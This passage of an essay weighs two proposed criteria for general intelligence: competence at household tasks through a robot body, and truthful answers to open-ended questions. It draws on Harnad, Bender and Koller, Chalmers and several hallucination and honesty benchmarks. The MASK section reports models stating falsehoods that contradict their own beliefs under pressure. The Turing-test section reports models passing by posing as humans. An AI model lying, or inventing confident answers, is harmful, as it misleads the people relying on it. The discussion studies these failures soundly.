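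Hawking's case supports only part of that conclusion. He could see and hear, and he had grown up with a working body. A brain taken from a person and kept in a vat would also have learned what it knows with the help of a body. Intelligence can evidently survive the loss of movement, but these cases don't show whether it can develop in something that has never sensed anything. The alien and the motionless being are imaginary, so they show only how people use the word "intelligent".

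Conner thinks the charge of anthropocentrism is unfair, because many people consider some molluscs intelligent. He takes the case for embodiment to be that an intelligent system must get feedback from its environment and adapt to it. This requirement is more plausible than having a human body, but some text-only systems meet it. For example, a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is adapting to feedback that is entirely text. Conner also objects that the examples concern intelligence, while the commentary is supposed to be about general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, points out another slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

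Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed a problem with the definition. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, which Story takes to include motor control, then the standard is already human-centred, and a disembodied alien could be intelligent without having AGI. Chen and colleagues could reasonably reply that motor control isn't cognitive, or that it is one of the few tasks that "almost all" allows a system to miss. But then whether a body matters depends on the definition, and the example of Hawking is irrelevant.

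The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by output alone. He argues that a large enough look-up table, like the one Ned Block described, could handle any keyboard task without being at all intelligent. He also thinks that knowing how engineers built a language model should weaken the inference from good answers to intelligence, just as shoppers, who can usually recognise fruit at a glance, should stop relying on this once they learn that many people have been making convincing fakes. Engineers can also work on making a robot look competent in a kitchen, so his objection counts equally against robots and is no reason to prefer the household criterion.

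### Harnad's pen pal and his robot

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would prefer the robot for a different reason. His *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) distinguished two versions of Turing's test. In the "pen-pal" version, a machine must exchange typed messages with a person, about anything and for as long as the person likes, without arousing suspicion. In the Total Turing Test, the machine must be a robot that does everything people do with objects and with each other so well that nobody can tell its behaviour from a human's, though its appearance doesn't matter.

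Harnad wanted to explain the human mind, so he wanted the test to include as much behaviour as possible. Many wrong theories can account for a fragment of behaviour, just as many wrong laws of motion would fit a few objects in a few situations. His later paper *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* argues that the pen-pal test constrains theories of the mind too little, and that requiring a match down to the neurons constrains them too much.

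Harnad also argued that at least some words must get their meaning from a connection to something other than words. Someone who knows no word of a language and has only a dictionary written in it will go from one meaningless string to another forever. He calls the question of how words get this connection the symbol grounding problem, and he thinks people ground their words in the ability to recognise and handle the things the words name. In support, he notes that evolution has produced many species with bodily skills and no language but, as far as he knows, none with language and no bodily skills.

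Harnad finds further support in John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself answering messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by following rules about the shapes of the symbols. He would pass the pen-pal test without understanding the messages, so following the same rules wouldn't be enough for a computer to understand Chinese. Harnad argues that this argument fails against a machine that appears to see, because Searle would have to do everything the machine does. If he received only the symbols that its light sensors produce, he would leave out part of the machine's work. If he looked at the objects himself, he would really see them.

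This doesn't prove that the robot understands anything, and Harnad says that no Turing test can guarantee a mind. A light sensor is also enough to block Searle's argument, so the argument gives no particular reason to require that a system have arms, let alone that it be able to do housework.

Harnad anticipated the objection that blind people have minds too. He answered that researchers should model the normal case before its pathologies, and that a mind probably couldn't survive the removal of every sense. Starting with the normal human case is sensible for explaining the human mind, but it isn't necessary for judging whether a machine is intelligent.

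He also expected grounding to affect performance. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" when it knew them only by hearsay, and he suspected that even a successful pen pal would need robotic abilities, though it might never use them. Language models have made his view less plausible. Johnson reports that the judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. No experiment has tested an endless conversation, but a machine can keep up a convincing conversation without ever having handled an object.

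*Peeking behind the screen* goes further than Harnad and claims that only something with an essentially human body and a human life could pass a rigorous text-only Turing test. It concludes that the test is too hard to be a reasonable measure of machine intelligence. This argument is about imitating a human. A system that has to answer truthfully can say that it has never had a headache, so the truthful-answer criterion doesn't require a human past.

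### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's grounding problem to language models. They distinguish the form of language (its marks, sounds or bytes) from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering that intention. A system trained only to predict text receives the expressions without the intentions, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

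Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing to each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Finally a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful advice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

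B would have had to answer through the same cable, so the octopus's interface doesn't explain its failure. Unlike the octopus, B has handled sticks and coconuts. The octopus has also read much less than a language model has. It overheard two people's messages, whereas a language model's training text can include physics lessons, building manuals and stories about bears.

Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. They assume that it can only memorise, but a system that had learned from text how sticks, levers and bears behave could combine these regularities to answer a new message. The answer would give the person facing the bear some help, though whether producing it counts as understanding is a separate question.

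It is unclear what evidence could count against the octopus argument. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But they also discuss programs that learn to translate using separate collections of text in each language. If these became as accurate as other translation programs, they write, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could likewise explain success at any text task by saying that the task doesn't require understanding. No text task could then disprove the prediction, and the argument would rest on the definition of meaning.

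The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, from records of successful and unsuccessful dialogue, or from tests in computer code that pair inputs with expected outputs. A chatbot trained on pictures, or on people's reactions to its answers, is therefore at least partly outside the argument, even if it has no body.

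### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Chalmers presents the grounding argument as resting on two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires senses. He thinks the first may be false, depending on whether textual input counts as a sense, but he mainly disputes the second. He suspects that it holds for humans, but it would have to hold for every possible thinker to rule out thought in AI systems.

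Chalmers asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, or even mental imagery, and that spends its time on arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, so he takes such a being to be possible unless someone finds a hidden feature of thinking that depends on the senses. He considers several candidates for such a feature. Some psychologists hold that concepts are partly made of sensory representations, which is plausible for the concept red but much less so for the concept two. Theories that tie thinking to the body or to the environment are likewise convincing for some thoughts but not for all.

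A pure thinker still couldn't fully grasp what red or loud means, or know how to ride a bicycle. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because it would have no connection with him. Chalmers argues that it could think about him if it could read and write, because it would see the name "Obama" in sentences written by people whose use of the name goes back, through other speakers, to Obama himself. Language would therefore connect it indirectly to the world. Its grasp of red would remain partial, like that of Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has learned all the physics of colour in a black and white room.

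Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think. Conceivability is weak evidence about actual machines, so the experimental evidence he cites is more useful here. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also processed images got equal or very similar marks in law exams and other standardised tests. Ellie Pavlick and colleagues found that models trained on text about colours and directions represent them in nearly the same arrangement as models that also use images. Chalmers also cites work in which a text-trained model needed only brief further training before its representations could guide the actions of a body.

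Text written by people with bodies therefore seems to contain much of what those people have learned through their bodies. However, the exam results are weak evidence of competence at housework, since a law exam hardly tests physical skills such as opening a stuck jar.

The boundary between reading and seeing is also less clear for machines than for people. When a program turns a picture into a list of numbers and a language model works out from the list what the picture contains, the model has processed only text, but Chalmers tentatively leans towards calling this a kind of sensing.

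### Describing an action and performing it

Knowing a lot about actions is different from carrying them out. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post *General intelligence test* proposes that a general intelligence is one that doesn't behave stupidly in an unfamiliar environment, and recommends keeping the choice of test secret. A commenter asked whether conversation already covers this, since people can discuss practical problems. The reply was that describing an action as well as a human could is different from performing it at that level, and that for movement in space the description is much easier.

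Practical competence and the ability to answer questions can exist separately. Most people can catch a ball without being able to solve the equations for its flight, while a text-only system might solve the equations but have nothing to catch with. Another participant in the discussion under *General intelligence test* objected that a test shouldn't penalise an AI for lacking a human body. In response, someone suggested connecting the AI to a joystick. If a system built for language could control mechanical arms well enough to catch balls, that would be "huge evidence" of general intelligence.

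The objector wasn't convinced. A computer can easily predict where a ball will go if it has a three-dimensional model of the scene. The hard part is getting that model from the sensors, and programmers could add a narrow program to do that, in which case catching the ball would reveal little about the rest of the system. The reply was that the system's origin matters, and that one can be sure it is generally intelligent only if it developed the skill without such additions. The objector pointed out that people also have dedicated brain systems for vision and movement, which general reasoning couldn't replace. Requiring a machine to manage without any would hold it to a stricter standard than humans. People show their generality when they learn skills that evolution did not prepare them for, such as flying a plane.

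*AGI is Here* applies the distinction to the models of February 2026. Its author judges them by four abilities: thinking, including new reasoning; planning; achieving goals; and enough flexibility to make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. In the author's view, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 fall short, if at all, only in flexibility. They can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but the author blames this mostly on the harness. The author is confident that the same models could make one given a few weeks and "some advances in robotics", though they might need to process millions of tokens (short pieces of text).

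Those advances could be of very different kinds. If the models need only a better gripper, the author is right to blame the harness. But if engineers first have to train a separate program to recognise bread, judge how hard to press the knife and correct a slip, they will have supplied an ability that the models lacked. *AGI is Here* offers no trial to show which is true, and its author says in the comments that it wasn't meant as a rigorous argument.

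Several readers named weaknesses that a robot body wouldn't fix. One said that the models' competence drops sharply outside coding. Another would have replaced the sandwich with "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops", meaning problems where it is hard to tell whether one is making progress. A system can attempt such problems through text alone. The harness may still be partly responsible for these weaknesses, because it also includes the software that stores a model's notes and divides up its work.

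### Telling a missing body from missing intelligence

A fair test is to have a person and an AI control the same robot. Suppose the person can do all of 20 household tasks by hand, but only 16 when operating the robot from another room with just its cameras and controls. The AI manages six of those 16. The robot's limitations explain the four tasks the person could no longer do, but not the ten that the person completed through the robot and the AI did not. If the person had also managed only six with the robot, the AI's score would not have been evidence that it lacked intelligence.

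Even the ten failures need interpreting, because the person has had decades of practice with cups and drawers, while the AI may lack a skill it could learn quickly. Repeating the test after both have practised with the robot would show how much practice narrows the gap.

Researchers could also replace the robot with a human helper who stands in an unfamiliar kitchen, follows typed instructions literally and types back what happens. A person gives the instructions in one trial and the AI in another, and both depend on the helper's reports. If the AI forgot to have the helper open the washing machine, it would do worse than a sensible person, and its lack of arms wouldn't explain the difference. This tests planning and everyday knowledge but not perception, because the helper does the looking, just as someone has to describe the maze to Great Palm.

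When a robot controlled by a language model succeeds at a set of tasks, engineers can test whether the model contributed by replacing it with a fixed script and running the same tasks again. If the robot does just as well, its success came from its other parts. The amount of training also matters. A model that learned to use a new arm in an afternoon must have had most of the necessary competence beforehand, whereas one that needed 100,000 demonstrations of sandwich-making probably got it from the demonstrations.

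Chen and colleagues would give that difference less weight. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good a player as one who took a year. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so for him the nine extra years are what matters. People who disagree about this could watch the same robot make a sandwich and reach different conclusions about its intelligence.

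### Is the household criterion necessary or sufficient?

Hawking's case shows that meeting the household criterion isn't necessary for general intelligence. For much of his life he couldn't have made a bed, and a definition of general intelligence that excluded him would be a bad one. Keller's case doesn't show this, since a deaf and blind person can do a great deal of housework. Someone who still thinks bodies matter can say that a generally intelligent system must have had bodily experience, or have unused bodily abilities, which is close to Harnad's view. But then a robot's success at housework is only indirect evidence of the experience or abilities that the criterion ought to require.

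Bender and Koller require less than Harnad, since photographs could supply some of the grounding. Chalmers holds that a system could think without any senses. Only Story's reading of the *Nature* definition makes housework close to necessary. If AGI means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and a large share of these involve motor control, a system that can't do any housework fails too many of them to qualify.

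The criterion is more plausible as a sufficient condition. Philosophy Bear's remark about illiteracy applies here, because people who can't read show their intelligence by what they say and do. A robot that could trace a leak, pack for a camping trip and join in a card game after hearing the rules would have a similar claim to intelligence. These abilities wouldn't be enough to pass Harnad's Total Turing Test, which also requires everything people can do in conversation. Maudlin would want to know how the robot worked before calling it intelligent, and Armstrong would want to know whether its engineers had seen the tasks in advance. If they hadn't, success across a wide range of household tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be evidence against it only if a person could have done the same tasks by controlling the same robot.

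## Whether truthful answers measure intelligence

The truthful-answer criterion can give the wrong result because a capable system may give false answers and a system with no intelligence may give true ones.

A system may answer falsely because it lacks the relevant knowledge, imitates people who are wrong, was trained in a way that rewarded guessing, or is pursuing some aim other than truth. Only the first cause directly shows that the system lacks something, and what it lacks may be a fact rather than an ability.

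*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) describes a case where GPT-3 lacked the ability to answer correctly. Asked to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152643. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the language model DeepSeek-V3 lacked a fact. The researchers asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so whether a model knows it is no measure of its intelligence. Giving a date despite the instruction not to guess is a more serious failure.

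The interface can also cause errors that look like stupidity. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Language models receive text in short pieces, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't receive the individual letters that a reader sees. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, overcame this by spelling the word letter by letter, and found one D.

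### Learning from people who are wrong

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people have written. A model gives each possible continuation a probability, and its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the writer wrote. A lower loss means better prediction.

Suppose 70 per cent of the writers who discuss cracking your knuckles claim that it causes arthritis, which is a misconception, and the other 30 per cent write that it doesn't. A model that matches these proportions has an expected loss of

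0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats.

A more truthful model, which gives the correct answer a probability of 95 per cent, has an expected loss of

0.7 × (−ln 0.05) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 2.11 nats.

The truthful model is therefore much worse at predicting text. A model that was completely certain of the truth would have infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to what most writers write.

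The model with the lower loss has learned how common the misconception is, and may also have learned that it is false. If the preceding text looks like a medical textbook, the same model could give the correct answer a high probability, because textbook authors rarely repeat the misconception. Its false answer to an ordinary question would then be an accurate prediction of what ordinary writers say.

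Better prediction can even produce more false answers. A small model that has learned nothing about knuckles might give each of the two answers a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69. As the model improves, its loss falls to 0.61 and the probability of the false answer rises to 70 per cent. If it always gives the more probable answer, it will now be wrong every time.

This argument covers only the stage at which the model learns to predict text. Companies then usually train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training makes it repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

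### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues called false answers that are likely in the training text "imitative falsehoods", and built a test to provoke them. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and superstition, that they expected some people to answer wrongly. They tested an initial set on GPT-3, removed the questions it consistently got right and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Because of this selection, the scores exaggerate how often GPT-3 would have been wrong in ordinary use.

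The test counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so "No comment" passes. The test therefore also measures whether each answer is informative. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both truthful and informative. Humans scored 94 and 87 per cent.

Those human scores come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. GPT-3 had no internet access. The 94 per cent is a rough estimate of what one person can do with a search engine, and it doesn't show how often people believe the misconceptions. A second person chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7 per cent of them. The researchers suspect that both people made some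 mistakes, but small differences between scores close to 100 per cent would still mean little.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17 per cent lower than one about 60 times smaller. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version gave the uninformative answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

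Part of the small models' advantage came from such empty answers, but the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers. To test whether the form of the questions confused the larger models, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these questions, so the form wasn't the main problem. This supports the imitation explanation, although the researchers couldn't rule out some other weakness related to the questions' meaning.

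*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trend with size reversed in still larger models, which became more truthful on the test as they grew. The 2021 result still shows that a more capable system can be less truthful, but it is no longer a reason to expect the largest models to be less truthful.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers this way. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they can end up favouring versions that guess.

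Students sensibly do the same in exams that don't deduct marks for mistakes, so a false answer given under these rules may be evidence of a good strategy.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a system should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so the 20 per cent guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

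| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth giving under the first three rules but not under the last. The system therefore has to know the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state it in each question. Otherwise a test could penalise a system for misjudging how cautious the examiner wanted it to be.

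### Facts that appear only once

Prediction training encourages guessing even before anyone marks the answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict text should be expected to state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns a model that generates statements into one that sorts them. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. They then compare the model's rate of false statements, err, with its rate of sorting mistakes, err_iiv, on an equal mix of valid and false statements:

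err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible false ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so this term is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and prediction training tends to make it small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state many false ones.

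The number of birthdays a model gets wrong depends on how many appear only once in the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item sampled will be new, which is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, about 20 per cent of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and the model should get at least about that share wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had established a similar result for a simpler setting without questions or "I don't know" responses.

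Further training can teach a chatbot to abstain, so the theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable in the finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also calls it a misconception that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations (plausible falsehoods of this kind). This seems right, because a program that knows no chemistry can avoid all false statements about chemistry by declining to answer.

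### Recent tests of facts and abstention

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test that separates wrong answers from abstentions. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer and chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than 40 per cent correctly and often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained.

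One question is when the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Few people could answer many questions like this from memory, so a low score is weak evidence that a system is unintelligent. The balance between wrong answers and abstentions is more informative.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it is less truthful. It answers almost every question and gets over three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

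Kalai and colleagues also gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models released in 2025, and stated the scoring rule in each question. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score means that, not counting abstentions, more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong when the penalty was 3, and more than a tenth when it was 9.

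These models had been told the penalty for a mistake, so the marking scheme can't fully explain their guesses. Training may have left them with a tendency to guess, or they may be bad at judging how likely they are to be right, which would be a real lack of ability.

A further experiment suggests that the models had some of the information they needed. The researchers had each model answer every question twice, independently, then judge whether its two answers agreed and abstain if they didn't. This check improved all four models' scores at every stated penalty, although it used no outside source of facts. It reduced accuracy under ordinary marking, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it.

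Other tests from 2026 show that knowledge and truthfulness can differ widely. *KGHaluBench* (2026) takes its questions from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8 per cent of the questions, but Llama gave false answers to 30 per cent and Gemma to 58.7 per cent. Llama therefore declined almost a third of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3 per cent. Declining too often is also a fault. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half the questions.

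*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Six models made something up 33.4 per cent of the time on average when asked what such a term meant, but were wrong only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. Many of the invented definitions therefore probably concerned terms that the same model would have recognised as fake. The question assumed that the term existed, and the model accepted the assumption. The models ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3, and those that declined more fake terms also tended to decline more real ones.

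Progress in stopping models from inventing software has been slow. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models writing programs refer to packages (ready-made pieces of software) that don't exist. Among five models, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a comparable 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per mention but the best rate per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests, so the ranking depends on how one counts refusals.

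A higher score for knowledge can also come with more confident errors. The website Live in the Future reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The model scored a record 57 per cent for accuracy on a test of knowledge, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one almost nine times out of ten. If these figures are right, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to just under 40 per cent of all the questions and declined only about 5 per cent. The website calls such results structurally inevitable, a stronger claim than that of Kalai and colleagues, who attribute them to incentives that people can change.

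### Stating what one doesn't believe

Systems sometimes give a false answer when they have the right one. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to find such cases. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as that the American poverty rate was 11.4 per cent in 2020. Testers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the statement is simply true or false. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and an answer under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

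The test therefore measures honesty and accuracy separately. A model is honest if its answer under pressure matches its belief, and accurate if that belief matches the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include asking a model for false statistics, asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and seeing whether it will stick to a falsehood it has already told.

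Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among those they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 per cent. No model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, since many answers were evasive. The main results compare models only with each other, so they don't show how often people would lie under the same pressure.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the fall. The test doesn't count any of a model's answers as a lie if its neutral answers are inconsistent, and smaller models are inconsistent more often. They may look more honest because they have fewer stable beliefs to contradict.

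"Lie" may not be the right word, because the test doesn't check whether a model intends to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues built that purpose into the situations. Their automatic scoring also agreed with human labels in only 86.4 per cent of a sample. But when they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth, its replies matched their labels 83.6 per cent of the time. Whether or not this counts as lying, these models often give one answer when asked plainly and the opposite when a task calls for it.

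Untruthful answers are a serious fault in an adviser, but they don't show a lack of intelligence. A model that gives the correct poverty rate in reply to a neutral question, but a false one in a press release for a client, has the correct information. Legg and Hutter's definition measures success at whatever goal the environment rewards, so a convincing falsehood would count towards intelligence if the environment rewarded persuasion. A small experiment also shows that honesty depends on the system's aim. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points, though the instruction contained no new facts about the topics.

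### Passing for human

The Turing test gives direct evidence that success in conversation doesn't require truth. In the experiments where interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each interrogator chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and some recruited online, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The researchers also ran a version with 15-minute conversations. In their earlier *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each interrogator spoke to only one witness, either a person or a program.

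Random guessing would pick the program as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that, and Llama-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, over a real person 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that some interrogators weren't very discerning.

GPT-4.5 and Llama got these results only when a prompt told them to adopt a particular human character and style. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and Llama to 38, though their knowledge was the same. Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test is "a game about lying for the models". Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes like a person, much as Turing had expected a machine to get its sums wrong on purpose.

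The same model could do well on either the Turing test or a test of truthfulness if given the appropriate instruction, but it couldn't follow both instructions once someone asked whether it was a machine. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people draw different conclusions from the Turing test results. Some take a pass as a sign of thinking, some accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they passed. Bergen thinks that the Turing test increasingly measures how human something seems.

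### True answers without intelligence

An encyclopaedia contains many true statements but has no intelligence. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program with a calculator for well-formed sums and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be more truthful than any chatbot, but it would not be intelligent.

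Ned Block's imaginary table contains a good reply to everything a person could type, so it would pass however many true answers a test required. This is an objection to defining intelligence as truthful answering. If a table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, intelligence must involve something besides giving them.

A lookup table of answers is a much weaker objection to treating truthful answers as evidence of intelligence. Suppose that at each point in a 20-word question, ten different words could sensibly come next. That makes 10²⁰ questions, and someone writing a billion answers a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete the table. Each extra word makes the table ten times larger, and people also paste in whole documents and ask about them. No existing computer could hold the table, so a real system that answers new questions well must work out at least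 some of the answers.

Someone would also have to fill in the table, and to do so correctly they would need to solve the problems in the questions. The answers would therefore be evidence of that person's intelligence rather than the table's. Chollet similarly attributes a chess program's skill to its engineers.

A partial table is a more realistic worry. A database of answers to the million most common questions might satisfy many people. If the examiner chose questions in proportion to how often people ask them, the database could pass, like the robot that does only a dozen routine chores.

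### What "understands" adds

The truthful-answer criterion is meant to exclude such systems by requiring that they understand the questions. This helps only if examiners can tell whether a system understands them.

On one reading, understanding is something beyond the answers themselves, such as the grounding that Harnad requires or Bender and Koller's grasp of a speaker's intention. Block's table lacks it by definition. No set of answers could then show whether a system has it. Examiners would have to look at how the system works or what it learned from, so the criterion would no longer be a test of question answering.

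The other reading treats understanding as the ability to handle changes in a question. Someone who understands a question can answer it when it is reworded, notice when a small change matters, and combine it with other things they know. Some philosophers think understanding requires more than this, but examiners can test for this ability, and the encyclopaedia and the database both fail the test.

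For example, a system might have memorised the well-known puzzle about drying shirts, in which ten shirts on a longer line still take an hour. The examiner can ask instead about a tumble dryer that holds five shirts and takes an hour per load, so that ten shirts take two hours. A system that repeats the memorised answer gets this question wrong, and one that always multiplies gets the washing line question wrong. Only a system that takes account of how the shirts dry gets both right. Lin and colleagues made equally small changes when they wrote their control questions, though for a different purpose.

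Rewording a question is another way to check for stored answers, because a lookup table needs a separate entry for each wording unless it has a way to recognise that two questions mean the same thing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduces a related test, which asks a model five factual questions separately and then combines them in one long question to see whether the answers stay the same. A model that gets a fact right only when asked about it separately has the fact but doesn't use it reliably.

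It is even harder to memorize answers to questions that combine facts. If a system has the birth and death dates of 1,000 people, an examiner can choose any of 499,500 pairs and ask which of the two lived longer. The system can work out each answer by subtracting the dates and comparing the results, while a table of stored answers would need an entry for every pair.

The best questions also include something that didn't exist during training. An examiner can invent the rules of a club, describe a dispute between two members and ask who is right. The question supplies all the facts, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on missing facts. The examiner should also include some questions that the rules don't settle and some that mention a nonexistent rule, because a system that understands should point out these problems. *PhantomBench* found that models accepted false assumptions in questions, and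 mentioning a nonexistent rule tests for that weakness.

This rules out a table of stored answers and makes memory a poor explanation for success, but none of it proves understanding in Harnad's or Bender and Koller's sense.

### How much open-ended truthfulness requires

People can ask about almost anything, and a system often has to solve a problem to answer truthfully and informatively. It has to follow a proof to say reliably whether the proof has a gap, read a lease to say whether the tenant may sublet, and work out what a program does to say whether it will crash. The skills these questions require have little in common beyond language. A system that answered nearly all such questions correctly, on material it had never seen, would have broad competence by any ordinary standard.

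The theory of prediction errors gives some support to this defence. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from false ones, because a generator has to reject every false candidate. A system that makes statements on many subjects and is rarely wrong must be able, at least implicitly, to tell true from false on all of them, and the database avoids this requirement only because it produces so few statements.

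The defence needs two scores, one for correct answers and one for false ones, because a system can get many answers right while guessing often, as with o4-mini, or give few false answers by declining to answer. Including obscure facts is fair only if the system may look them up, since otherwise the test will mostly measure memory.

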